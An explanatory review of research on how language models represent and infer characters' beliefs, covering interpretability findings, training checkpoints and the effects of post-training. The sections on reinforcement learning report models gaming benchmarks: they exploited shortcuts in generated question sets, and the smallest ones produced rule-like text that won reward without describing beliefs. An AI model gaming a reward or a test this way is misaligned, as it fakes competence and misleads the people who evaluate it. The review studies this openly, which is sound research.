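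The algorithm first gives each character, container and drink a label for its order among things of the same type. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first container and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs.

The model then binds each character to a container and a drink. At the word "beer", it stores copies of Bob's label and the bottle's label alongside the label for beer. At "coffee", it does the same with the labels for Carla and the cup.

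When the question asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model copies the labels "first character" and "first container" to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there compare them with the labels stored at the two drinks. The labels match at "beer", but at this stage the heads retrieve only the label "first drink" from there. Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.

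The model then uses the label "first drink" in the same way, in a step called the answer lookback. Attention heads match it against the labels of the drinks in the story and bring back the word "beer" itself.

Both lookbacks depend on ordinary attention. The label at the last token goes into the query, the copy at the earlier token goes into the key, and the information stored next to that copy goes into the value. When the two labels match, the earlier token gets most of the attention weight. In the section on sudden jumps, finding a head that attended to "basket" didn't explain why it did so. Here, attention goes to the drink because the labels stored with it match those of the character and container in the question.

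To test this account, the researchers carried out each swap on 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. In one test, the question was about the cup, so the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the paired story, the characters and containers appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were new. The cup came first and contained tea, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers then copied the running vector at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story.

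If that vector contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer", because beer is the first drink in the story it is now processing. When the researchers made the swap at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither question. When they made it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So for many layers the model had identified the drink by its place in the order but had not yet retrieved the word.

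This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. Neither carrying the word forward from the start nor recognising the plot and retrieving a memorised answer would explain why the model outputs "beer".

The researchers also tested a prediction about when a swap should have no effect. They first swapped the order labels of the characters and containers but kept the activations at the drinks fixed. The labels in the question then matched the wrong drink, and the answer changed. When the researchers let the activations at the drinks update too, the labels changed on both sides of the match, so the labels in the question still matched the right drink and the answer mostly stayed the same.

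### When one character can see another

So far nobody in the story sees what anyone else does. The researchers then added that Bob can see Carla's actions but she cannot see his. Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee, although he did not fill it.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. At the sentence describing the relation between the two characters, the model creates a label for that relation. One copy of the label stays at that sentence, and another goes to later tokens, including those of the question. When the copies match, attention heads bring forward information about Carla, which the model uses to answer the question about Bob.

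They tested this by copying activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where that character could not. Copying only the activations for the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink when done in layers 10 to 23. Copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither worked alone, but copying both sets did. This is expected if the model has to match two copies of a label, because replacing only one would prevent a match.

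The table shows where the steps appear in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

| Step | Where in the prompt | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels of characters and containers | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels stored together with the drink's label | The drinks | 33–38 |
| Order label of the right drink | Last token | 34–52 |
| Model fetches the drink itself | Last token | 52–56 |
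| Label for who can see whom | Visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Model matches the two copies of that label | Visibility sentence and later tokens | 24–31 |
| Information about the observed character | Question and answer tokens | After 31 |

The researchers are less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves, but they think it is probably Carla's order label. When they stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the swaps worked less often, which fits that guess but doesn't prove it.

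### Larger casts and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the swaps on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B and found the same steps. The models come from different companies and differ nearly thirtyfold in size, so these steps are probably not an accident of one training run.

It is less clear how far the account extends beyond stories with two characters. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could answer correctly when no character saw another, but none did so consistently when the story said who could see whom. The researchers repeated their swaps only on the easier stories and only in Qwen2.5-14B, where they found the same steps.

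In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists by giving nine models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asking who loved what. When a list had 20 such groups, order labels controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for those in the middle. There, copying in a label often led the model to answer from a nearby group, as if the label gave only a rough position.

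The models made up for this in two other ways. They used the word in the question to find its partner directly, so "Ann" led to "pie" wherever Ann was in the list. They also used pointers to the answer word, which worked only if that word was in the text. An algorithm that combined all three methods predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. None of these lists involved beliefs, but finding Bob's drink requires the same kind of retrieval, so order labels alone are unlikely to explain how a model keeps track of a story with many characters.

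Prakash and colleagues also tried some of their swaps on BigToM, the collection of stories that includes the one about Noor. The order label of the right answer appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as in the restaurant stories, but the model represented it with different directions in its activations. The proposed algorithm seems to apply to both kinds of story, though the model implements it differently in ways that the researchers cannot yet explain. They call this evidence preliminary because changing one detail of a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent, which rules out many of the swaps.

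### One store for what she thinks and what is so

The restaurant stories are a limited test of social inference because nobody in them is ever mistaken. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. A false-belief task is harder because the model has to keep what a character thinks separate from what is true.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) examines how language models separate what a person believes from what is true. It covers models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. In the basic example, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it is. The researchers varied the order of the two statements so that a model could not succeed by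 repeating the last colour it had read.

Steele and colleagues first looked for where the model stores the colour that Anna has in mind. They trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Copying only the part of the activations along these directions from a story about red into a story about blue was meant to change the answer from "blue" to "red". Critics object that a flexible enough search can make a network seem to follow an algorithm it does not use, so they kept the search to simple linear directions and compared the results with those for random ones.

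The story may state a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or the model may have to infer it, as when Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. Steele and colleagues searched for the relevant directions separately for stated and inferred beliefs, then tested each set on the other kind. They measured transfer, which is 1 if the directions work as well on the other kind of belief as on the kind they came from, and 0 if they work no better than random directions.

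In the models without post-training, transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97, so these models seem to store the colour in largely the same place whether they read about the belief or had to infer it. The match was imperfect, as only about three of the eight directions in each set were shared. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for inferred beliefs still worked well on stated ones, with a transfer of 0.89, but transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was only 0.47.

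Stated and inferred beliefs differ in how the colour gets into the store. When Qwen2.5-7B had to infer Carol's belief, changing which painter she saw changed its answer in 99% of cases. When the story stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what made no difference to the model's answer. The results for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B were similar. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model fills the store directly when the story states a belief, and that when it has to infer one, it uses a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found.

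The 99% figure shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw, and such a figure would be hard to get from a model that ignored her viewpoint. But the researchers changed the text, not the activations, so the result does not show the steps between the text and the answer. They acknowledge that they have not located the part of the network that performs this inference.

### How the model chooses between the belief and the fact

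Steele and colleagues found no mark in the store showing that "blue" was only Anna's belief. Directions they had trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about the cup's real colour, with an average transfer of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B.

A probe would have suggested otherwise, because in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B the researchers could use one on the activations at a colour word to determine without error whether the word came from the statement about belief or the one about reality. The activations at the word therefore contain that information, but not in the part that the researchers had found to control the answer.

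The model chooses between belief and fact later, where it processes the question. To find this choice, the researchers used a separate text in which someone has a belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. They copied a few directions from that text into the point where the model was about to complete the sentence "The cup is". The model would normally output "red", the real colour. If the copied directions carried a colour, the output should change to "green". If they carried only an instruction to report the belief, it should change to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is.

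The model's answer was always the believed colour from its own story, never the colour from the other text. The method also worked in reverse, with directions from a text about reality turning an answer about Anna's belief into one about the real cup. Steele and colleagues call these directions routers. Beliefs and reality have separate routers, and using the wrong one had at most 28% of the effect of using the right one, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before they tested the Mistral and OLMo models.

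They also removed the directions during an ordinary run, with nothing copied in from another text. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on what Anna believed fell from 96% to zero when they removed the directions for beliefs, and accuracy on the real colour fell from 100% to 2% when they removed those for reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect. A swap can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, but these removals show that the model needed the directions to answer normally.

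The same store may also hold beliefs about beliefs. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, directions trained on simple beliefs transferred at 0.90 to the question of what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-14B, this nested question had its own router. Each result comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues treat both as preliminary.

### From 3 billion to 7 billion parameters

The ability to infer what Carol thinks from what she saw rose sharply between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Three models with about 3 billion parameters, from different families, failed the test, and three with 7 billion passed. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 87% right, but it scored 28 percentage points higher when events came in one order than in the other, which suggests that it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned.

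Here again, the apparent size of a jump depends on how researchers test the model. When Steele and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the same small Qwen model scored 87% whatever the order of events. It could already make the inference, but not reliably without examples. But examples did not help it keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact. It learned a strategy from them that depended on the order of the statements, and its answers about beliefs got worse. Keeping the two separate does seem to require a larger model, at least in the Qwen family, the only one in which the researchers compared both sizes.

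### How much of the ability these steps explain

For some short stories written to a template, researchers can now describe in some detail how a large language model answers a question about a character's belief. They can identify which information the model stores at which words, how it retrieves that information, and where it selects between a belief and a fact. They can also predict the wrong answer the model will give when they change one of these steps. Nobody could do this when Kosinski published his first results in 2023.

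The two accounts fit together only partly so far. Prakash and colleagues describe how the model finds the right drink, and Steele and colleagues describe how it keeps a belief apart from the truth. The router might be part of what Prakash and colleagues call a pointer, the copy of a label that goes into the query. To find out, researchers would have to change the queries and keys directly.

Neither account covers some of the hardest parts of social inference. The stories state who saw what, so the model does not have to work out what someone could see. The containers in the restaurant stories are opaque, so they avoid the difficulty of Ullman's transparent bag. Prakash and colleagues also tested only stories the model had answered correctly, so their account does not show which step goes wrong when a model fails. It is also unclear whether these steps are specific to reasoning about minds.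 Sahin and colleagues found that similar machinery handles outdated photographs, and Steele, Wen and Han's *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports shared routing for beliefs, fiction and the past.

The accounts explain even less about why training produced this arrangement. Prakash and colleagues offer the intuition that a model reads the story before the question, so it would be useful to store labelled information that it can find later instead of working out every possible answer in advance. That is plausible, but it applies to any text that refers back to something earlier. It doesn't explain why a model would learn to use information about who saw what, or why it needs 7 billion parameters to do so reliably.

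Steele and colleagues slightly narrow down when in training the model acquires the store. The store in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B closely matches the one in the version without post-training, so the model must have acquired it in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues left the question of how such representations develop to later work.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) began to address that question using an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. They told models that someone held a false belief about a fact, such as where the 2026 World Cup final would take place, and then asked about either the belief or the fact. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, switching off a single attention head lowered accuracy on questions about the belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the fact was still 71%. The model's general ability to predict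 text hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also used Pythia's checkpoints to see when such heads became important. The model was good at reporting other people's beliefs after only 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and switching off the head hurt its performance more as training went on. This task is easier than a false-belief test, since the prompt states the belief and the model may only have to copy it. The result shows when one component appeared in one small model, but not what in the training text or the training goal caused it to develop this function.

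## The view that the ability must be explained by how it is learned

Researchers could watch that attention head become important because Pythia's makers had published copies of the model from throughout its training. Some researchers think any explanation has to include this kind of history, because two models can learn to give the same answers in different ways. Only earlier copies can show what a model learned first, what it had to know before it could learn the rest, and which stage of training produced the ability.

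Psychologists study how children develop for similar reasons, and Rivière and colleagues borrow two of their questions, whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually and which simpler abilities come before it. If a model learned during training to predict where Sally would look for her marble before it learned to identify where the marble was, it would probably not be reasoning about the scene.

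Researchers can study only a few models this way. Most companies release only the finished version and keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell what data a model was trained on between two checkpoints. Two studies from 2026 therefore used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the checkpoints and the training data.

### Grammar first, beliefs much later

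Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models of four sizes on the 192 passages about moved objects, using 50 evenly spaced checkpoints from each model's pretraining. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter model's grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs like "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". The model should give the correct sentence in each pair the higher probability.

The model got more than 80% of these pairs right within the first 25 billion tokens of training, and its grammar stayed good. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the passages, and even then its scores fluctuated.

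By any of the figures Kouwenhoven and colleagues report, the model needed more than ten times as much text to get above chance on false beliefs as it needed for grammar, but the figures are inconsistent. They write that the false-belief task took about 25 times longer. Their percentages of the training text, 0.05% for grammar and 12.5% for false beliefs, give a ratio of 250, and their token counts give a ratio of about 12. The "0.05%" is probably a misprint for 0.5%, which would give the ratio of 25, because the 25 billion tokens they report for grammar are roughly 0.6% of the about 3.9 trillion the model read in this stage.

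This order fits the idea that a model has to learn grammar before it can follow who knows what. But a model would probably learn grammar first even if it didn't use grammar to answer questions about beliefs, because nearly every sentence in the training text gives practice in grammar, while few depend on someone being mistaken.

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

Averaging the researchers' results at the end of pretraining over the two endings, "thinks" and "goes to get", shows what happens as the models get larger:

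| Parameters | Character missed the move: % correct | Character saw the move: % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 | 76 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 84 |
| 13 billion | 74 | 54 |
| 32 billion | 91 | 55 |

The largest model does very well on questions about false beliefs, but it does little better than guessing when the character has watched the object move and knows where it is.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same tendency across all 17 models they tested. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier. Adults do slightly worse on true-belief passages than on false-belief ones, but the gap is much smaller than in the models.

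To see how this developed in OLMo 2, the researchers used a stricter score that counted a model as right only if it answered correctly with both endings. By this measure, scores on true and false beliefs diverged during pretraining. The smaller models ended up better on true beliefs and the larger ones on false beliefs, so the difference between them was not just that the larger models had developed further.

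### Adding and subtracting "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspected that the larger models had learned to expect a mistake after the word "thinks", as the linguistic account predicts. They tested this by steering the instruction-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which responded very differently to the two endings.

They took pairs of passages that differed only in their endings and recorded the model's activations at the last token. Subtracting the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks" gave a direction, v. While the model read a new passage, they changed its activations h at one of the middle layers:

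h′ = h + λv

This should make the model respond as if the passage had said "thinks" when λ = 1, and should have the opposite effect when λ = −1. For each of the 12 stories, the researchers calculated v from the other 11, so the direction could not contain details of the story they were testing.

Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12. Adding v to passages ending with "goes to get" raised accuracy if the character had missed the move (a false belief) and lowered it if the character had seen it (a true belief). Subtracting v from passages ending with "thinks" had the opposite effect. Adding v to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, which fits this pattern less well, perhaps because doubling the effect disrupted the model.

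This is good evidence that something about the ending's wording changes the model's answer, regardless of what the character saw. It is weaker evidence that the word "thinks" is responsible, because the researchers tried no other verbs. One ending also describes a state of mind and the other an action, so v may represent more than the meaning of one verb. Because the experiment used a finished model, it cannot show which part of the training text led to this habit.

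### Where the object is and who put it there

Rivière and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 2 with Pythia suggests that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. The largest Pythia model stayed at chance. It had 12 billion parameters but was trained on only 299 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

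The two families also differ in their data and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the amount of training text. But Pythia's training ended at about the point where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 began to stay above chance, so it may have ended too early.

Rivière and colleagues then looked for simpler abilities that might come first. They gave the models the same stories with new endings that tested where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generally improved on these facts before it improved on beliefs, and its final scores on them were higher.

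We would expect that order if the model used the facts of a scene to work out what people believed, but other results make this explanation harder to accept. Throughout pretraining, the model failed to name the person who had put the object in its original place, and favoured the person who moved it later. Yet it was best at predicting the first person's beliefs.

The model could generally name the person who moved the object, so its mistakes about that person's beliefs are odd too. When the last sentence said what the mover "thinks", only one other model, a tiny Pythia with 14 million parameters, favoured the old location. The 13-billion-parameter model seems to have learned several partly separate responses to these stories rather than one consistent picture of who did what and who knows what.

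The two studies report very different figures for some of the same passages. With "goes to get" and a false belief, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 54% according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues but 30% according to Rivière and colleagues. The lower figure is an average over checkpoints from the whole of pretraining, including many from before the model had learned much, whereas the higher one comes from the last checkpoint. Side by side, the two sets of figures give a rough idea of how each model changed:

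| Parameters | Belief | Ending | Average over pretraining, % | End of pretraining, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | False | "goes to get" | 28 | 4 |
| 7 billion | False | "thinks" | 62 | 56 |
| 7 billion | True | "goes to get" | 69 | 100 |
| 7 billion | True | "thinks" | 54 | 69 |
| 13 billion | False | "goes to get" | 30 | 54 |
| 13 billion | False | "thinks" | 68 | 94 |
| 13 billion | True | "goes to get" | 78 | 90 |
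| 13 billion | True | "thinks" | 50 | 19 |

By the end of pretraining, the smaller model strongly favored the object's real location after "goes to get", regardless of what the character had seen. The larger model got better at three of the four kinds of passage but much worse at the fourth, where the character knows the truth and the passage uses the word "thinks".

Rivière and colleagues found that much of this happened near the end of pretraining, when the larger model's accuracy on those true-belief passages dropped just as its accuracy on false beliefs with "goes to get" rose. They call the changes sudden, but they spaced their checkpoints further and further apart, so these late changes could have been fairly gradual. The timing still suggests that whatever helped the model with false beliefs also hurt it on true ones.

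### What post-training changes

Hu and colleagues asked whether pretraining is enough for theory of mind or whether a model needs some form of post-training. The OLMo 2 results show that pretraining is enough for the false-belief passages, but post-training can still change the answers. Post-training rewards a model for helping the person it is talking to, and some researchers had suggested that this might teach it to take other people's perspectives.

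OLMo 2's post-training has the usual three steps: training on examples of good responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Rivière and colleagues found that post-training markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on false-belief passages that use "goes to get", and that the improvement came mostly from the first two steps. They consider these passages the best test of inferring beliefs because they lack the cue "thinks". Post-training did not fix the model's poor answers on true-belief passages that use "thinks".

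Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that the first two steps improved performance on false beliefs, particularly in the smaller models. Performance on true beliefs mostly stayed the same, but the largest model got worse. They suggest that this model may have learned the general form of the false-belief test so well that it applied that form even when nobody was mistaken.

Results were similarly mixed in their wider sample of models. Instruction training improved answers overall and appeared to reduce the weakness on false beliefs with "goes to get", although the reduction could have been close to zero. Models with further training in reasoning also did better overall, but the ending affected their answers even more than before. They did worse on true beliefs and on false beliefs with "goes to get".

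The test may have been unfair to the reasoning models. It measured the probability of each of the two locations as the next word, so a model couldn't write out its reasoning first. The result shows how reasoning training affects a model's immediate answer, so it doesn't contradict the finding by de Haan and colleagues that Claude handled altered stories better when it reasoned.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, and found that the results varied from test to test. The reasoning models did better in every comparison on one collection of social questions, but did worse in every comparison on another, which uses conversations between characters. Results were mixed on a third, Hi-ToM, which asks what characters believe about each other's beliefs.

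Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter version's score fell from 70.5% to 64.8% on the conversations but rose from 67.4% to 72.9% on the collection where reasoning models did well.

Gong and colleagues argue that too much reasoning hurts models' performance. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers made it stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer.

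A simpler explanation for part of this may be that an output limit cut R1 off before it answered some of the Hi-ToM questions, in which case forcing it to answer earlier would help. The researchers limited a model's whole output to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at that length.

De Haan and colleagues draw on research on mathematics and programming tasks, which found that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach more efficiently. If the same is true of social inference, pretraining explains most of the ability, and reasoning training explains why the model uses it more reliably.

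### Rewarding models for right answers about beliefs

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models directly on social questions. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions with up to three nested beliefs, then tested the models on questions with four, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

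The smallest model's score on the four-belief questions rose from 24% to 86%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. But its written reasoning suggests that it had not learned to follow four nested beliefs. The models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote less and less as their scores rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, while its responses became 88% shorter. Training the smallest model on only questions and correct answers, without any reasoning, raised its score on the four-belief questions even further, to 88%.

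The largest models kept writing out their reasoning, and some of it was useful. Lu and colleagues took the reasoning of one 7-billion-parameter model, removed the conclusion and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, examined whether such gains carry over to other tests. They trained seven versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on a different combination of three collections of questions. Each version's scores rose sharply on the collections it had trained on. On OpenToM, a collection of stories that none of them had trained on, the versions scored between 57% and 62%, while the original model scored 59% when it reasoned step by step.

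They also found an odd pattern when they trained the model on Hi-ToM questions with one to three nested beliefs:

| Nested beliefs in the question | Before training, % correct | After training, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Two | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| Three | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| Four (not in the training data) | 34.2 | 94.2 |

After training, the model did best on the questions that should be hardest. When Sarangi and Salam trained it only on questions with four nested beliefs, its score on the simplest questions fell from 65.8% to 35%. They concluded that it had learned to exploit some regularity in how a program generates the stories.

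Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a regularity in Hi-ToM in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the scene, whatever the other characters saw. This rule gets 95% of all the questions right and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight collections they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training and both of the sources that Lu and colleagues used.

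They then repeated the training on collections in which they had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 46% before training, 83% after training on correct answers alone, and 89% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. It scored 79% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

The more important differences appeared when the test changed. Zhong and colleagues changed details in the stories so that the right answer was different, for example by making a character dislike something instead of liking it. The model trained only on correct answers dropped from 83% to 66%, while the model trained to reason dropped from 89% to 81%. In another experiment, they trained models only on questions about what one person believes and tested them on beliefs about beliefs. The untrained model scored 46%, the model trained on answers 65%, and the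 model trained to reason 74%.

So a small model can learn something about beliefs that carries over to harder questions, provided the training data don't offer an easier way to get the reward. How far it carries over is less clear. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score only from 67.5% to 70.4% on the collection of conversations, which was not part of its training. The model gained nine points on another new collection, but Zhong and colleagues had found shortcuts in that one.

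Shortcuts also make the newest result harder to interpret. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a short rule before answering. For the story about Noor and the milk, the rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte. Across four collections, Qwen2.5 models trained this way averaged 74.2%, compared with 67% for models trained to reason freely.

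Two of the four collections are among those with shortcuts. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 12.3 and 10.5 points over free reasoning on those two, but less than two points on each of the others, where it was already above 90%. The reward also didn't depend on whether the rule was true. When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer made its answers worse, while rules from larger models usually improved them. The smallest models had apparently learned to produce text that looked like a rule and helped them score, but didn't soundly describe what anyone believed.

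### What the order of learning can prove

A record of when a model learned each ability can rule out some explanations. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 predicts where a character will look but cannot name that character as the one who first put the object away. So it can answer the question about belief without being able to answer the one about who put the object away. Its activations could still contain this information in a form that the question does not bring out.

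Showing that one ability led to another is much harder. The model learned where objects were before it learned what people believed about them, but the locations could just be easier to learn. There is also only one training run at each size to examine. In the experiments with many random seeds, training on the same data could produce different rules at different times, so another run of the 13-billion-parameter model might not show the same late change.

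Post-training gives better evidence about causes because researchers can compare the same model before and after a particular step. The reinforcement learning studies also change the training data and measure the effect. They show that two models can make similar gains on the questions they trained on but differ greatly in how well those gains carry over beyond those questions. These studies identify training that can teach a model to answer such questions, but a model like OLMo 2 may have learned to answer them in a different way during pretraining.

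To find that out, researchers would have to change the pretraining text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to do this with simple facts. Adding documents relevant to a fact consistently helped models learn it, and removing such documents made learning less likely. But some models failed to learn a fact after training on extra documents about it, and some learned one after the researchers had removed the documents they thought relevant. Performance on a belief task would probably be harder to control this way, because no single set of documents states the answer.

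OLMo 2's published checkpoints and data should make a more limited experiment possible. Researchers could take a checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model from before its late change and continue training it several times on the original text. They could then repeat this with an edited text, in which other passages of the same length replace those where "thinks" introduces a mistaken belief. If the model trained on the edited text still got better at false beliefs but no longer got worse at true ones, the removed passages would be the likely cause of the original model's tendency to treat beliefs as mistaken, and the improvement on false beliefs would need another explanation.

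## The view that large networks need a higher level of description

A complete history of how OLMo 2 came to predict a mistake after "thinks" would be a list of changes to 13 billion parameters. Some researchers believe that such a list, whether of training steps or attention heads, cannot count as understanding because nobody could comprehend it all. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst needs only the temperature, the pressure and a few facts about the tank. These researchers want to find a few variables that similarly summarise what a network's parts do.

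### What emergence means in complexity science

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets out the position most fully. All three researchers work at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Wei and colleagues used "emergence" to mean an ability that only the larger models had. In this paper, a system has an emergent property when its parts have become organised so that a shorter description, in new variables, predicts what the system will do. Choosing these variables is called coarse-graining. Good variables "screen off" the details, which means that someone who knows the variables would gain nothing useful from the details. Fluid dynamics, for instance, uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without the position and momentum of each molecule.

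They list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them. Adding more parts may produce a new organisation that has a simpler description. The system may change abruptly from one phase to another, as water does when it freezes. It may use compressed internal representations, or build everything it represents from a small set of basic elements. Finally, what it learned for one task may work on quite different ones.

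A jump in test scores does not by itself show that anything inside a language model has reorganised. When water freezes, a single quantity, the temperature, has changed, and the molecules have visibly reorganised. "Scale" in a language model, however, refers to billions of separately trained parameters and an enormous amount of text. A program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. This objection would hold even if every jump remained under better scoring methods.

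Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complex structure. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure because of how its simple, nearly identical atoms interact. Brains, economies and language models, by contrast, take in much of their structure from a complicated environment. Emergence is harder to establish in these systems, since a model might just copy the regularities in its training text one by one. If it does, the more fully human writing describes how mistaken people behave, the less the model needs a compact concept of belief.

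Krakauer and colleagues give OthelloGPT as an example of better evidence. Researchers trained this small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its activations came to represent the board. The board position is a good coarse-grained variable because, together with whose turn it is, it determines the legal moves, whatever the earlier moves were. But Krakauer and colleagues are not fully convinced, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves.

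Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish having many abilities from having intelligence. A calculator contains efficient methods for many kinds of sum, but it cannot adapt one of them to a new problem. Physicists reuse the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues reserve "intelligence" for this kind of reuse, in which a few ideas solve many problems, and in September 2025 they argued that language models had at best shown emergent abilities. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses more recent breakthroughs that mathematicians made with AI. Such results show greater ability, but under Krakauer and colleagues' definition they count as intelligence only if the model reached them by reusing a few general ideas.

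For social inference, the corresponding question is whether a model uses one concept of belief for lies, jokes, surprises and apologies, or a separate routine for each. The models that could describe what a partner knew but failed to act on it in the simulated house look more like they have separate routines.

### Short rules that predict a model's answers

People already have a coarse-grained theory of each other, based on beliefs and desires. Krakauer and colleagues point out that this theory often predicts what someone will do, without any knowledge of their neurons. The same theory might work for a language model. "The model represents Sally's belief" would then be a useful description, provided that it predicted the model's answers better than other descriptions did.

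The view is appealing partly because a higher-level description can need fewer rules. Suppose there are ten ways for Sally to learn where the marble is, such as seeing it, hearing about it or finding a note, and ten things that depend on what she believes, such as where she looks, what she tells Anne and whether she is surprised. Linking each way of learning directly to each consequence takes 100 rules. Linking them through a belief takes 20, ten leading to the belief and ten leading from it.

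A way to compare such descriptions comes from Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*. They define a behaviour as a rule, B, that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, and look for the rule that minimises:

length of B + α × H(M | B)

Here H(M | B) is the uncertainty remaining about the model's output, M, given the rule's prediction, and α weights that uncertainty against the rule's length. A copy of the whole model would leave almost no uncertainty but would be too long to explain anything.

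The 192 passages about moved objects make a good test case. Consider three rules of about the same length. The first is that the model names the place where the object really is. The second is that it names the old place after "thinks" and the new one after "goes to get". The third is that it names the place where the character believes the object to be. The accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues reported for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining are enough to work out how often each rule matches the model's answers:

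| Parameters | Real location, % | Wording, % | Character's belief, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 74 | 52 | 52 |
| 7 billion | 77 | 71 | 57 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 78 | 64 |
| 32 billion | 32 | 64 | 73 |

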